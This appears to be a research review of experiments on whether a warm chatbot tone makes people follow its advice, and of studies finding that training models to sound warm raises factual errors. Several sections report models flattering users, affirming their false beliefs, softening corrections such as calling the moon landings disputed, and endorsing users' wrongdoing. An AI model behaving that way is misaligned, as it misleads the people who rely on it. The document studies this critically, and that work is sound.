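In a survey of 178 users, competence predicted whether people wanted to keep using a chatbot better than warmth did (standardised weights of 0.45 and 0.19). Warmth predicted liking better than competence did (0.41 and 0.27), partly because the questions about liking asked whether the chatbot was kind, polite and approachable, which are themselves signs of warmth. Ratings of warmth and competence rose together, which is consistent with a halo effect, but the more competent chatbots may also have been friendlier.

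*LearnLM* (2024), a report on adapting Google's Gemini models for teaching, also found that learners were more willing to use an AI tutor again if they saw it as warm, and separately if they saw it as competent. *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, by Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues, found that both perceptions predicted how receptive people were to an AI teammate. Receptivity included willingness to use the teammate's knowledge, which is closer to following advice. All of these results are correlations between people's own ratings, not measures of reliance.

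### How warmth could lead people to follow advice

A warm tone could increase reliance in several ways, and experiments could tell them apart.

People may infer good intent from friendliness, because a friendly advisor seems to be on their side and so has no reason to mislead them. If so, tone should matter less once people know whose interests the advisor serves, and more for a product recommendation than for a historical date, which nobody gains by misreporting. In Greubel and colleagues' index fund experiment, disclosing a bank's interest did not reduce its chatbot's influence, so people may not think much about motives even when they have reason to. Friendliness also doesn't always suggest good intent. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes work by Zhang and Zhao in which trust in an AI's moral advice depended on whether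 its style suited the seriousness of the situation.

A warm reply may also make a decision feel less risky. In Mayer and colleagues' model, whether someone acts on trust depends on how risky the situation seems. Reassurance could lower that risk in people's minds without changing how likely they think the advice is to be right. Researchers could test this by asking people separately how likely the advice is to be wrong and how bad a mistake would be. If the explanation is right, warmth should change only the second answer and have little effect on decisions when nothing is at stake.

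Some people may find it hard to contradict a friendly advisor. In two small studies by McKee and colleagues, each with 30 people, participants thought politeness was more appropriate towards AI systems than towards ordinary tools with similar uses. A polite person might agree with a chatbot in the conversation and then ignore its advice, as patients sometimes do with a doctor's. Researchers could detect this by comparing what people tell the chatbot with what they later decide in private. An experiment that records only the private decision would mostly miss the polite agreement.

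Warmth could also discourage people from checking answers, as a confident tone did when Sah and colleagues charged participants for feedback. Suppose people check 40% of a neutral chatbot's answers and 20% of a warm one's, always find the truth when they check, and follow every answer they don't check. They would follow all the right answers from both chatbots, but 60% of the neutral one's wrong answers and 80% of the warm one's. Warmth would then increase overreliance without increasing the use of correct advice. Researchers could measure the difference in checking directly from logs of searches and clicks, and warmth's effect on overreliance should disappear if nobody can check.

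If warmth works through a halo effect, people would rate the warm advisor as more competent, and showing them its record of right and wrong answers should remove most of warmth's effect on whether they follow its advice. Several of these processes could operate at once, so asking people afterwards why they followed the advice would not be enough to tell them apart.

### Why warmth is weak evidence of accuracy

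Because an advisor's confidence can vary from answer to answer, it can help a listener tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an advisor is right 70% of the time and sounds confident on 80% of right answers but only 40% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a confident answer then has an 82% chance of being right. If the advisor is equally friendly whether right or wrong, a friendly answer still has only a 70% chance of being right.

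Warmth can help people choose between human advisors when the main danger is dishonesty. A mechanic knows whether a car needs new brakes, so the customer has to decide whether to believe the mechanic. If friendly mechanics cheat less often, friendliness is useful evidence of honesty. Friendliness is little help when an advisor is honest but ignorant.

A friendly manner is limited evidence of honesty. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick note that people see warm behaviour as easy to control, since even someone unkind can be pleasant when it benefits them. People therefore give more weight to one mean act than to one kind act when judging character. When judging competence, they give more weight to a success than to a failure, because ability is hard to fake.

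A chatbot's tone is even easier to control. A developer can make a model sound caring or curt with one line of instructions, without giving it any new knowledge. The tone therefore reflects the developer's choice, and a company may choose warmth to help users or to retain them. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people do treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. But that sender is human, and people may not be as cautious when the chatbot is the advisor.

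A model's friendliness doesn't indicate whether a particular answer is correct. Its confidence would be just as uninformative if a developer instructed it to sound sure of everything. But Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's internal probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, so a developer could make the model's expressed confidence follow those probabilities.

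## Whether people follow a warm chatbot's advice more

A friendly tone is weak evidence that an answer is right, but it could still make people follow the answer. Few chatbot experiments have given people the same advice in a warm and a neutral tone and compared their decisions, and the results of those experiments conflict. Other experiments measured trust instead of decisions, or changed the advice along with the tone.

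### Trivia questions with a friendly chatbot

In one of the most direct tests, *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six obscure multiple-choice questions and showed a chatbot's answer beside each. Every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, with the wrong ones assigned to questions at random. When asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, for example, the chatbot named either bottlenose dolphins (right) or Asian elephants (wrong).

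Each participant had either a neutral or a warm chatbot throughout. GPT-4.1 wrote a right and a wrong answer to each question in a neutral style, and the warm chatbot then rewrote them. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warmth of the warm chatbot at 5.66 and the neutral one at 4.78. Both scores are above the midpoint, so the experiment compared a very friendly chatbot with a mildly friendly one.

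People could also ask the chatbot further questions, click a button for a Google search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The table shows the estimated effect of the warm style on their actions. The odds of an action are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 2 means the warm style doubled the odds. The log-odds figure, which the statistical model estimates directly, is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the style made no difference.

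| What participants did | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 0.72 | 2.05 | .030 |
| Agreed with a right answer | 0.66 | 1.93 | .057 |
| Agreed, all answers | 0.47 | 1.60 | .077 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.75 | .347 |
| Answered correctly, all questions | 0.18 | 1.20 | .225 |
| Sent the chatbot a message | −0.72 | 0.49 | .388 |
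| Visited another AI source | 0.24 | 1.27 | .751 |
| Visited an ordinary web page | −0.59 | 0.55 | .502 |

Only the first effect is statistically significant. Its odds ratio of 2.05 means that someone who would accept half of a neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept 67% of a warm one's. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.9, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

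More agreement with wrong answers did not clearly make people less accurate. One reason is that each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of two other wrong ones.

### Whether warmth acts only on errors

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth makes people agree with the chatbot specifically when it is wrong. They reason that a wrong answer often conflicts with what people find elsewhere, and that a friendly tone sways people towards the chatbot when this conflict leaves them uncertain. They also think people don't notice this effect. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining how they had decided whether to trust the answers, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

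Warmth's estimated effect on agreement was 0.72 for wrong answers and 0.66 for right ones, each with a standard error of about 0.34. The first estimate is just inside the usual threshold for significance and the second just outside it, but they are too close to show that warmth affects only errors. If uncertainty about conflicting sources were the cause, the effect should be clearly weaker for right answers, which other sources would tend to confirm. A simpler reading is that people agreed somewhat more with the warm chatbot whether or not it was right, but even that is uncertain because the effect for all answers together was not significant.

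The model's estimates can be converted into rough percentages for a typical participant.

| Estimated chance | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a right answer | 75% | 85% |
| Follows a wrong answer | 35% | 53% |
| Finds the right answer when the chatbot is wrong | 15% | 12% |

In percentage points, the rise is larger for wrong answers (18 points against 10), mostly because people already accepted most of the right answers, which left less room for an increase. If these figures were exact, a person whose chatbot was right half the time would answer 45% of questions correctly with the neutral version and 48% with the warm one. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would answer 69% and 78% correctly. A warm tone that increases agreement in general could therefore help people who rely too little on an accurate chatbot. This assumes the warm chatbot is as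 accurate as the neutral one, but training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

Another weakness is that Yazan and colleagues adjusted the estimates for several things they measured after participants had seen the chatbot's answer. These included people's confidence in their own answer, how familiar they found the topic, how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot, and how many pages they had visited. The researchers measured general trust in chatbots only at the end of the experiment. The chatbot's tone could have changed any of these.

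Adjusting for how difficult people thought a question was for the chatbot would remove part of warmth's real effect if cheerful answers persuade people by making questions seem easy for it. The adjustment could also exaggerate the effect, because it compares people who gave similar difficulty ratings instead of the two randomly assigned groups. Perceived difficulty was the strongest predictor of agreement with wrong answers, perhaps because people who rejected an answer then said the question was too hard for the chatbot. Comparing the share of wrong answers each group accepted, without adjustment, would avoid the problem.

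The researchers also excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. These people may have relied on it the most. If the warm chatbot had more of these users, excluding them would hide some of its effect.

Warmth could also increase reliance by discouraging people from checking answers. This experiment found no sign of that, but it could easily have missed such an effect. Checking was mostly a personal habit. 82 participants visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Because people differed so much, the estimate of tone's effect is very imprecise, and the odds ratio for visiting an ordinary web page could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.1.

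### An assistant that argues against experts

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, got a different result when the chatbot argued a case instead of answering questions. They asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city facing worsening floods. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood-barrier system, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

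They then questioned a GPT-5.4 assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards they made both judgments again. The assistant never told them how to decide, but the researchers counted a switch from approving the budget to rejecting it as following its advice.

The assistant made the same arguments to everyone, in one of four styles. The warm versions opened by praising the user's question and added emojis. The tailored versions explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. The table shows the average fall in confidence in the experts and the share of people who switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. It also shows the answers' length and reading ease, a score based on word and sentence length that is higher for easier text.

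| Assistant | Fall in confidence | Switched to rejection | Words per answer | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 60.3% | 97.5 | 26.4 |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54.2% | 118.5 | 39.6 |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 57.5% | 97.6 | 33.9 |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56.4% | 118.8 | 44.3 |

The assistant whose answers were neither warm nor tailored lowered confidence in the experts the most. With untailored answers, warmth made the fall in confidence about 7.7 points smaller (p = .022), after adjustment for personality and experience with AI. With tailored answers, warmth made the fall 4.0 points larger, but this difference was not significant. Averaged over both, warmth had no detectable effect. The effect of warmth therefore depended on whether the assistant also tailored its answers, and the experiment doesn't show that friendly assistants are less persuasive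 in general.

Warmth made no detectable difference to decisions. Among people who had first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after talking to a warm assistant and 57% after talking to a neutral one, with the tailored and untailored groups combined. These figures come from 291 people, so a true difference of up to about 11 points in either direction is possible. The trivia experiment's main estimate, an odds ratio of 2.05, would raise 57% to about 73%, which is outside that range. Only the smallest effects plausible in that experiment would fall within it.

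The experiment also had no group that reconsidered the budget without an assistant, so it can't show how much of the switching the advice caused. The advice probably caused some of it, because only 9.5% of those who first rejected the budget later approved it. The decision had no correct answer, so the researchers could measure reliance but not overreliance.

The warm answers were as long as the neutral ones but scored higher for reading ease. When the researchers adjusted for reading ease, the estimated effect of warmth shrank by about a third and was no longer significant. Reading ease did not clearly predict the fall in confidence either. Because warmth and reading ease changed together, the adjustment can't show which mattered.

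Length can't explain why warmth had different effects with and without tailoring, since tailoring added about 21 words in both tones. The longer, tailored answers were also less persuasive than the short ones when the tone was neutral. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident in GPT-3.5's answers, but the text added here was mainly analogies and references to the user's background, which gave no further evidence about the budget.

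Yazan and colleagues suggest that the neutral assistant may have seemed more competent, and that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade. Their ratings are inconclusive. On a scale called competent trust, the neutral, untailored assistant scored 5.09 out of 7 and the others scored between 4.79 and 4.87, but these differences were not significant. The scale also measured the assistant's perceived integrity more than its ability, because its questions were about whether the assistant was honest and unbiased.

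### Trust in conversational advice

Studies that measured trust have found more consistent effects of style. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask one question of what they believed was a new AI health assistant. It gave false information in either a highly conversational style or a less conversational one. People trusted the highly conversational version more. That style also made them less inclined to see the assistant as a mechanical system that can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions.

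The assistant's false claims included one that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State news article, reports that participants rated conversational answers as more credible even when the information was blatantly wrong. But the experiment used only false claims, so it can't show whether the style raised trust in false claims more than it would have in true ones. Participants also didn't have to make a health decision. And conversational answers may seem more relevant as well as friendlier. Sundar describes them as very specific to what the user asked.

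Liao and Sundar also tested whether checking tools reduce misplaced trust. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, some could choose whether to click one, and the rest had no tool. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of participants checked when they had the option.

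People who chose to click may already have had doubts, like those who paid for feedback in Sah and colleagues' experiment. Comparing everyone who had to click with everyone who had no tool would avoid this problem. The warning icon resembles the general notices many chatbots display below their answers, so those notices may also do little to reduce trust.

Yazan and colleagues also cite *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), in which Takayanagi and colleagues found that people trusted an extroverted AI advisor more even though its advice was objectively worse. The result doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the advice differed as well as the personality. Extroversion also isn't the same as warmth, since an extroverted advisor may be talkative and energetic without seeming especially kind.

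### A friendly tone and agreement with the user

A chatbot can be friendly without agreeing with the user. After a quarrel, for example, it can gently tell someone to apologise or curtly tell them they did nothing wrong. If researchers only ask a model to be supportive, it may change both its tone and its advice. The experiment then can't show which change influenced people.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, varied warmth and endorsement separately. They asked 804 people to imagine being in one of four disputes adapted from posts on a Reddit forum, where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read an AI reply that either endorsed the poster's actions or agreed with the forum, and that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. They then rated how far they were in the right and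 how willing they would be to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Endorsement raised people's belief that they were in the right by 2.07 points on the rating scale, or about 62%, and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.34 points, or about 28%. Tone had no significant effect on either rating and didn't detectably change the effect of endorsement. The 95% confidence intervals for both endorsement effects extend about 0.3 points either way. If the groups were similar in size, the estimates for tone should be about as precise, so the study would probably have detected a tone effect of even 0.5 points, about a quarter of endorsement's effect on people's belief that they were in the right.

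The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the tone moderately affected how much participants trusted the AI on moral matters. If so, a warm style can make people trust an AI advisor more without changing how they judge their own behaviour.

Two more experiments support the conclusion that endorsement matters. In one, 801 people read the neutral replies, with some told that a person wrote them and others that an AI system did. The stated source had no significant effect on either rating, but endorsement again had large effects. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. A sycophantic model made them 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. These effects are smaller than the others, perhaps because people already had settled views about their own conflicts.

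People also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. The 11 leading models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Users of an ordinary chatbot may therefore often get friendliness and agreement together, and the effect of the agreement could be mistaken for an effect of the tone. The trivia and flood experiments largely avoid this problem. In the trivia experiment, the researchers prepared the chatbot's answers before participants had expressed any view, and in the flood experiment they didn't tell the assistant which decision the participant had made.

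### Why the results differ

The table compares what the researchers changed in each experiment and what they found.

| Experiment | What varied | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues, trivia | Praise, emojis and emotional words | Agreement, accuracy and checking | More agreement with wrong answers; no detectable effect on accuracy or checking |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | Praise and emojis; tailoring | Confidence in experts; decision | Warmth less persuasive without tailoring; no detectable effect on decisions |
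| Liao and Sundar | Conversational style; checking tools | Trust in false health claims | More trust with a conversational style |
| Takayanagi and colleagues | Personality, with a difference in advice quality | Trust | More trust in the extroverted advisor despite worse advice |
| Cheng and colleagues | Tone; endorsement of the user | Judgment of own conduct; willingness to make amends | Large effects of endorsement; no detectable effect of tone |

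Only the trivia experiment found that a warm tone changed what people chose, and that evidence is weak. The experiments may disagree partly by chance, because a real effect of moderate size could be statistically significant in one experiment and not in the next, especially with a few hundred people in each.

The tasks also differed. Most participants knew little about the trivia questions, so they may often have been undecided, and even a small effect of tone could have changed their answer. In the flood experiment, people had already made a decision and read an expert assessment that contradicted the assistant. In the disputes, they could judge the behaviour for themselves. These differences fit the idea that people resist advice more when they already have an opinion, but no experiment has varied both the chatbot's tone and whether people already have an opinion.

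Warmth might work because people infer good intentions from friendliness. If so, it should help most when they have a reason to question the advisor's motives. An assistant that argues against a group of experts about a flood budget gives them such a reason, unlike a chatbot that names an animal in a trivia task. Yet warmth increased agreement in the trivia task and made the untailored assistant less persuasive in the flood task. These results are the opposite of what the explanation predicts, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to rule it out. Some people may have seen praise from an advisor who was arguing a case as flattery meant to win them over.

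Other evidence fits the idea that a warm tone makes a decision feel less risky. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Xiao and colleagues (2024) in which warmer chatbots lowered people's perception of risk but did not make them more willing to accept the chatbot. If warmth works this way, it would have had little risk to reduce in the flood experiment, where the city was fictional and a bad decision had no consequences for participants.

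Differences in the surface cues can explain only some of the conflict, because both experiments by Yazan and colleagues used praise and emojis but got different results. The effect of these cues may depend on the setting. Yazan and colleagues cite Glikson and colleagues (2018), who found that smiling emoticons made people seem less competent in formal settings without making them seem warmer. A smiley may suit a question about animals better than an assessment of a public budget.

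Neither experiment tested empathy, such as recognising that a user is worried and responding to the worry. Empathy may be a larger part of warmth when people ask about their health or relationships. The human-like style in Cheng and colleagues' experiment included emotion and personal connection, but it had no detectable effect on people's judgments. However, participants only imagined being in the dispute, and a caring reply may matter more to someone who is upset about a real one.

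### One conversation or many

All of these experiments measured people's responses in a single session, but many people use the same chatbot for months. Over time, a user might become attached to a warm chatbot and follow its advice more. A user who keeps finding errors might instead stop responding to its tone. One participant in the trivia experiment complained that the chatbot was often wrong despite being so cheerful.

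Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind experiment. The 992 participants talked with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. One group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a survey, and the third's had no personal information. The experiment varied personalisation, not warmth, but its results show how responses to advice can change with repeated use.

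Participants' reported willingness to accept and act on the advice rose in all three groups by about 0.08 points per session, or roughly 0.3 points over the five days for the group without personalisation. Ratings of the model's competence and usefulness, and of how close people felt to it, rose by about 0.14 or 0.15 points per session. Personalisation did not detectably speed up any of these three increases.

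On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to take the advice than the group without personalisation, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with a survey profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that advice may feel intrusive when a model seems to know the user too soon. The memory group had no earlier conversations to draw on, so the instructions to personalise may have affected the advice by themselves. By the fifth day, the estimated gap had halved to about 0.19 points for the survey group. For the memory group it was still about 0.26, and the change was not significant. A single-session experiment would have measured only the larger first-day gap, and might have overstated how much personalisation puts people off.

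The rise over time doesn't necessarily come from using the model. Each day had its own topic, and some topics may have led to advice that was easier to accept. The analysis also left out the people who began the sessions but didn't finish them, about 10%, and they may have liked the model less. A growing willingness to take advice doesn't show overreliance either, because people may have learned that the advice was useful.

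After the last conversation, the researchers tested overreliance with a separate task. People had to suggest alternative uses for a household item, and the AI offered both plausible ideas and impossible ones. Neither form of personalisation made people accept more of the impossible ideas. The memory group accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones, but the researchers had not planned to test this and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

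Akbulut and colleagues also describe a longer trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), which varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users and found some effects on their attachment to it. Attachment could make people more willing to follow advice, but they could also return for company and make their decisions elsewhere. To find out which happens, researchers would have to assign people to a warm or neutral chatbot for several weeks and regularly include advice known to be right or wrong.

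## What happens to accuracy when a model is trained to sound warm

In the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the warm chatbot only rewrote the neutral chatbot's answers, so both were right equally often. Developers usually make a chatbot friendlier by training or instructing the model itself, which may change the content of its answers as well as their tone. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute tested this in an April 2026 *Nature* paper. They trained five models to sound warmer, and all five made more factual errors.

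### How the researchers made the models warmer

The researchers started with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. They drew equal numbers of six types of conversation, including factual questions, requests for advice and requests the chatbot had refused, for a sample of 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. GPT-4o then rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, reassurance and informal language. The researchers told it to keep the meaning, content and factual accuracy exactly the same, and they compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals.

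The researchers fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. The number before "b" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the version of each model from the end of the second pass.

The researchers scored warmth with a measure called SocioT Warmth. An older language model, GPT-2, calculates how probable a text is after openings such as "My friend said" and after openings such as "The stranger said". The more probable the text is after the first kind of opening compared with the second, the higher its warmth score. The measure captures only one part of warmth, whether a text resembles the speech of someone close, but human raters also found the trained models warmer than the originals.

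### How many more errors the warm models made

The researchers gave each model four sets of questions. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and Disinfo covers conspiracy theories. MedQA contains medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded as if the user were asking about a relative. They used 125 questions from Disinfo and 500 from each of the others. The models answered in free text, GPT-4o marked the answers, and humans checked a sample.

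The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The simple average is 6.8 points, while the researchers' main estimate, which adjusts for differences between tasks and models, is 7.43 points.

They also asked the questions with an added sentence in which the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship with the model, or said how much was at stake. In another version, the user stated a wrong answer as their belief. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

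| What the message contained besides the question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A remark about the relationship | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap by 60%, while anger and happiness made no detectable difference. The researchers wrote only five statements for each broad category, so the result for sadness depends on very few sentences.

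Sycophancy explains only part of the 11-point rise in errors when users state a false belief. Warm models already made about 6.8 points more errors when the user expressed no belief or emotion, so the stated belief accounts for roughly 4 of the 11 points. In their summary, the researchers say warm models are about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief, which matches an 11-point rise if the original models got about 27% of these questions wrong.

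### Why the headline figures are higher

Error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, and the average rise was below 10 points on each of the four tests. In the paper's abstract, the researchers give a range of 10 to 30 points, which can therefore describe only some models, tests or kinds of message. The models differed widely. In the chart of results by model, the scale is marked up to 6 points for GPT-4o and up to 25 for Qwen-32b.

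The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), reports these percentage points as percentages. It describes the warm chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate" and as making 10% to 30% more mistakes. But if a model's error rate rises by 7.4 percentage points, from 20% to 27.4%, the model makes 37% more mistakes and is about 9% less accurate.

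Read literally, the press release overstates the typical loss of accuracy and understates the growth in mistakes. Errors rose by an average of 60.3% relative to each task's original error rate. This figure is high partly because the original models made few errors on some tasks, especially Disinfo. A rise of 5.4 percentage points from a starting rate of 5% more than doubles the errors.

### What the controls rule out

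Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the Oxford Internet Institute researchers looked for other explanations. They first gave the models two standard tests, MMLU for broad knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. This makes a general loss of ability unlikely for the four larger models. But MMLU is multiple-choice, and a model that can pick the right option might still give a vague or wrong answer in conversation.

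Warm and original models refused harmful requests about equally often on AdvBench, a set of such requests. This is some evidence that training did not weaken the models' safeguards, which would have made them more willing to promote conspiracy theories.

Answer length explains little of the warm models' higher error rate. Their answers were shorter (734 characters on average, compared with 877), and longer answers contained slightly fewer errors, but adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

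The most important control was to train models to sound cold instead. The researchers had the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional style, and fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the original models' rates. They were always lower than the warm models' rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't always lower accuracy. The warm and cold versions of GPT-4o are harder to compare because the researchers had to train the cold one more gently to keep it stable. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), tested cold training only on the other two models.

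The researchers also told the original versions of these three models to be warm, without training them further. Errors again tended to rise, but less consistently than with training. The largest increases, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when users stated a false belief.

### A reply with a neutral comparison

Cold training isn't a neutral comparison, because direct answers may be more accurate, which would hide damage from the fine-tuning. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) therefore compared models trained on ShareGPT conversations with their original replies to models trained on the same conversations with warm replies. They used 15,870 conversations and three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The table shows how scores changed after fine-tuning, in percentage points. MASK, the source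 of the Disinfo prompts, here measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

| Test | Llama, original replies | Llama, warm | Qwen3, original replies | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek, original replies | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
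| MASK | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

On the first three tests, models trained on the original replies lost 6.3 points on average and models trained on warm replies lost 5.9, so the warm replies did no clear extra harm for these models. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the loss came from a mismatch between casual, multi-turn conversations and the tests, which mostly consist of single questions.

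This weakens the case against warmth but doesn't overturn the Oxford result. Shi and colleagues trained their models on about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, and each training step changed the models more, so they had more chance to lose earlier skills. Their models were also all small. The only model in both studies is Llama-8b. It was the only one that lost general knowledge in the Oxford tests, and the Oxford researchers never trained it to be cold. Both findings could be right if fine-tuning itself harms small models and warmth harms larger ones.

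The tests differed too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which give a model little room to soften an answer. Their sycophancy test asked for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research, so it did not repeat the test with false beliefs. Models without the warmth training already chose the user's opinion about 94% to 96% of the time, so warmth could hardly have raised the figure.

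Some of their other results suggest that warmth does reduce accuracy. When they gave Llama-8b the Oxford instructions for a warm style, without training it, its score fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. A mismatch in training data can't explain these drops. But the same instructions raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a detailed prompt helped it organise its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, given the same instructions, lost only 1 point on TruthfulQA and 2 on MedQA.

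Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set from tasks like those in the tests. Training Llama to sound warm on this set left its scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA unchanged. They did not train a neutral version for comparison, so practice on similar questions may have offset a loss from warmth. On MASK, the warm versions scored 7 to 29 points lower than versions that learned to be warm only for emotional requests and direct, firm or professional for others.

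They also criticise the SocioT Warmth score because it matched people's judgements of which of two replies was more empathetic only 31% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. This is a good reason not to use the score alone to compare degrees of warmth. It matters less for the basic Oxford comparison, where human raters also judged the models warmer.

### Why warmth might lower accuracy

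One explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate warmth with agreement. People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship, so friendly text may contain fewer direct contradictions. Training a model to sound warm could then also make it less likely to contradict the user. That would explain why just instructing a model to sound warm can cause errors, and why the accuracy gap grows when the user states a false belief.

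*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) offers some support. In this study, 13 small open models played characters who differed in agreeableness. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters were also more sycophantic. The other four did not show this pattern, and in the largest of these four, GPT-OSS 20B, the more agreeable characters were less sycophantic. An agreeable character is also not quite the same as a warm assistant, since the word "agreeable" may itself lead a model to make the character agree.

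Another possibility is that GPT-4o weakened some corrections when it rewrote the training replies. The researchers checked 50 messages, which could have missed this. If 3% of the replies, about 110 in all, had lost a clear correction, a random sample of 50 would have a 22% chance of including none of them. The cold models' results don't rule this out, because cold rewriting would tend to make corrections sharper.

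Some of the warm models' answers soften corrections. Rocher and colleagues report that one warm model, asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, replied that there were "lots of differing opinions out there". The original model confirmed that the landings were real and called the evidence overwhelming. The warm reply doesn't deny the landings, but it makes the question seem less settled than it is.

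Soft corrections can also leave people misinformed, even when the corrections are accurate. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), crowdworkers rated the accuracy of a statement before and after reading a model's reply. The replies ranged from explicit correction to plain agreement, and some of the indirect corrections in between began by affirming the user. Most forms of correction did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate. A test that marks a gentle correction as right could therefore underestimate how often a warm model misleads people.

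The researchers also suggest that people who rate answers during training may reward warmth over correctness. Fine-tuning for warmth could then strengthen a tendency the model already had.

### Warm replies to disagreeable users

If models learn to agree because warmth and agreement occur together in their training data, developers could add examples of warm replies that don't give in to the user. Cheung and Yang tried this in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (June 2026). They used GPT-4o to rewrite the user's side of about 3,000 ShareGPT exchanges so that the user sounded sceptical, blunt and hard to please. They then rewrote the replies to be warm and calming, without matching the user's hostility or accepting harmful premises.

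Cheung and Yang fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on these exchanges and gave them 300 harmful instructions. All four complied less often than before, whereas ordinary warmth training made two of them comply more often. When the researchers rewrote only the users' messages, the models became safer but mostly gained little or no warmth, so the calm replies were also needed for warmth.

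The paired method raised SocioT warmth scores about half as much as ordinary warmth training did in Llama and Mistral, and at least as much in the other two models. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference in compliance between the two methods was statistically significant only for Llama. On a second set of 265 harmful prompts, it was significant for Llama and SmolLM3. MMLU scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points compared with the untrained models.

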